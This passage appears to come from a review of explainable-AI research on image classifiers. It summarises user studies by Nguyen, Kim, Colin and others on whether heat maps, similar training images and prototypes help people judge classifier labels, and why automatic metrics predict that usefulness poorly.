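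Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people to accept or reject labels from ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. One group saw the network's confidence but no explanation. The others saw the confidence and either a heat map or the three most similar training images from the predicted class. One heat map method finds the most prominent object without using the classifier. Another, extremal perturbation, searches for a fixed-size area that maximises the class score.

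| Shown with the confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

About two thirds of the test photographs were mislabelled, and half of those were mislabelled because of adversarial perturbations. A person who rejected every label would therefore have scored about 67%, better than any group did on dogs. On ImageNet, people shown similar training images did significantly better than people shown Grad-CAM. On dogs, people shown either similar training images or extremal perturbation did significantly worse than people shown only the classifier's confidence.

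Heat maps look better when Nguyen and colleagues leave out the adversarial images and weight the rest by how often they occur in ImageNet. The network alone, with a fixed confidence threshold for accepting its labels, was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence reached 84.8%, and people with heat maps did six to eight points better than the network alone. But the map of the prominent object, which contains no information about the classifier, produced a gain in the same range, so much of the benefit may come from directing people's attention to the object. For dogs, showing people similar training images raised accuracy to 82.9%, from 81.1% for the network alone, while heat maps lowered it.

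All the explanations except the map of the prominent object also made people more likely to accept a label. As a result, people agreed with more of the network's mistakes on adversarial photographs of dogs. In a separate test with machine learning researchers, six who saw similar images averaged 76.7% and five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%, but such small groups could differ this much by chance.

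People may value explanations even when they gain little from them. Participants in the studies by Kim and colleagues said they would choose a network without explanations only if it were more accurate, by an average of 6.2 points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk ones.

### Do automatic scores predict usefulness?

Two studies suggest that automatic tests are poor predictors of how useful an explanation is to people, and that researchers still need user studies to choose a method. Nguyen and colleagues compared three measures of how well an explanation map locates the object with how often people correctly judged whether the classifier's label was right. The correlations were 0.15 to 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet and between −0.12 and 0.07 in every other case. Kim and colleagues also found almost no relation between such measures and people's confidence in a prediction.

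These measures test only location. Colin and colleagues tested faithfulness metrics instead and found that none of them predicted when a method would help people. A map can rank pixels correctly without giving a person a rule to apply to other photographs.

These user studies date from 2021 and 2022, so they did not test newer methods such as Reveal-IG. Higher scores on automatic tests are not good evidence that the newer methods would help people more.

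### Why the results are mixed

One explanation, which fits much of the evidence, is that heat maps show where the evidence is but not what it is. A classifier that uses the snow behind a husky has a different map from one that uses the husky, so the location shows which cue it used. When the classes are two similar breeds, the map marks the dog whether the label is right or wrong. Nguyen and colleagues found that their heat maps often marked a large part of the body without identifying a particular feature. Similar training images can show a difference in colour or pattern, but they don't help if the viewer cannot tell the breeds apart. Colin and colleagues found that the difficulty of recognising what a map highlights predicted the map's failures better than faithfulness metrics did.

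Methods that show what the classifier responds to, including the concept methods described earlier, may do better. In *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts*, Schneider and Vlachos (2022) train a second network to rebuild the photograph from one layer's activations. Details that it cannot rebuild may be ones the classifier discarded. Rebuilding also blurs the picture by itself, and comparison with a reference network trained only to copy photographs shows how much. Non-experts could identify a range of concepts in the rebuilt pictures, but this does not show that they could find a classifier's mistakes.

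Task difficulty is another possible explanation. People who already recognise the object can judge the label without a map, and a map may not help those who know nothing about dog breeds. Maps did, however, help people with unfamiliar leaves. Some official labels used as correct answers were also debatable, including about 63% of those for the medium-difficulty ImageNet photographs that people got wrong when shown similar training images.

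The way researchers present an explanation can also make a task harder or easier. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises Kim and colleagues for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales and for hiding the similarity values that prototype networks use. Colin and colleagues object that simplifying complicated explanations gives those explanations an unfair advantage. For example, ProtoTree has 511 decision points, but participants had to judge only the last two. They still did poorly, and their ratings of how similar two image patches were correlated at only 0.06 with the network's.

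Viewers may read their own reasons into a map. Someone who sees a bright patch on a bird's wing may think of the wing's colour, although the network may have used its texture or outline. This would explain why people found so many wrong answers convincing. Because the guess fits the location shown on the map, looking at the map longer will not reveal the error, but changing the wing's colour and running the network again would.
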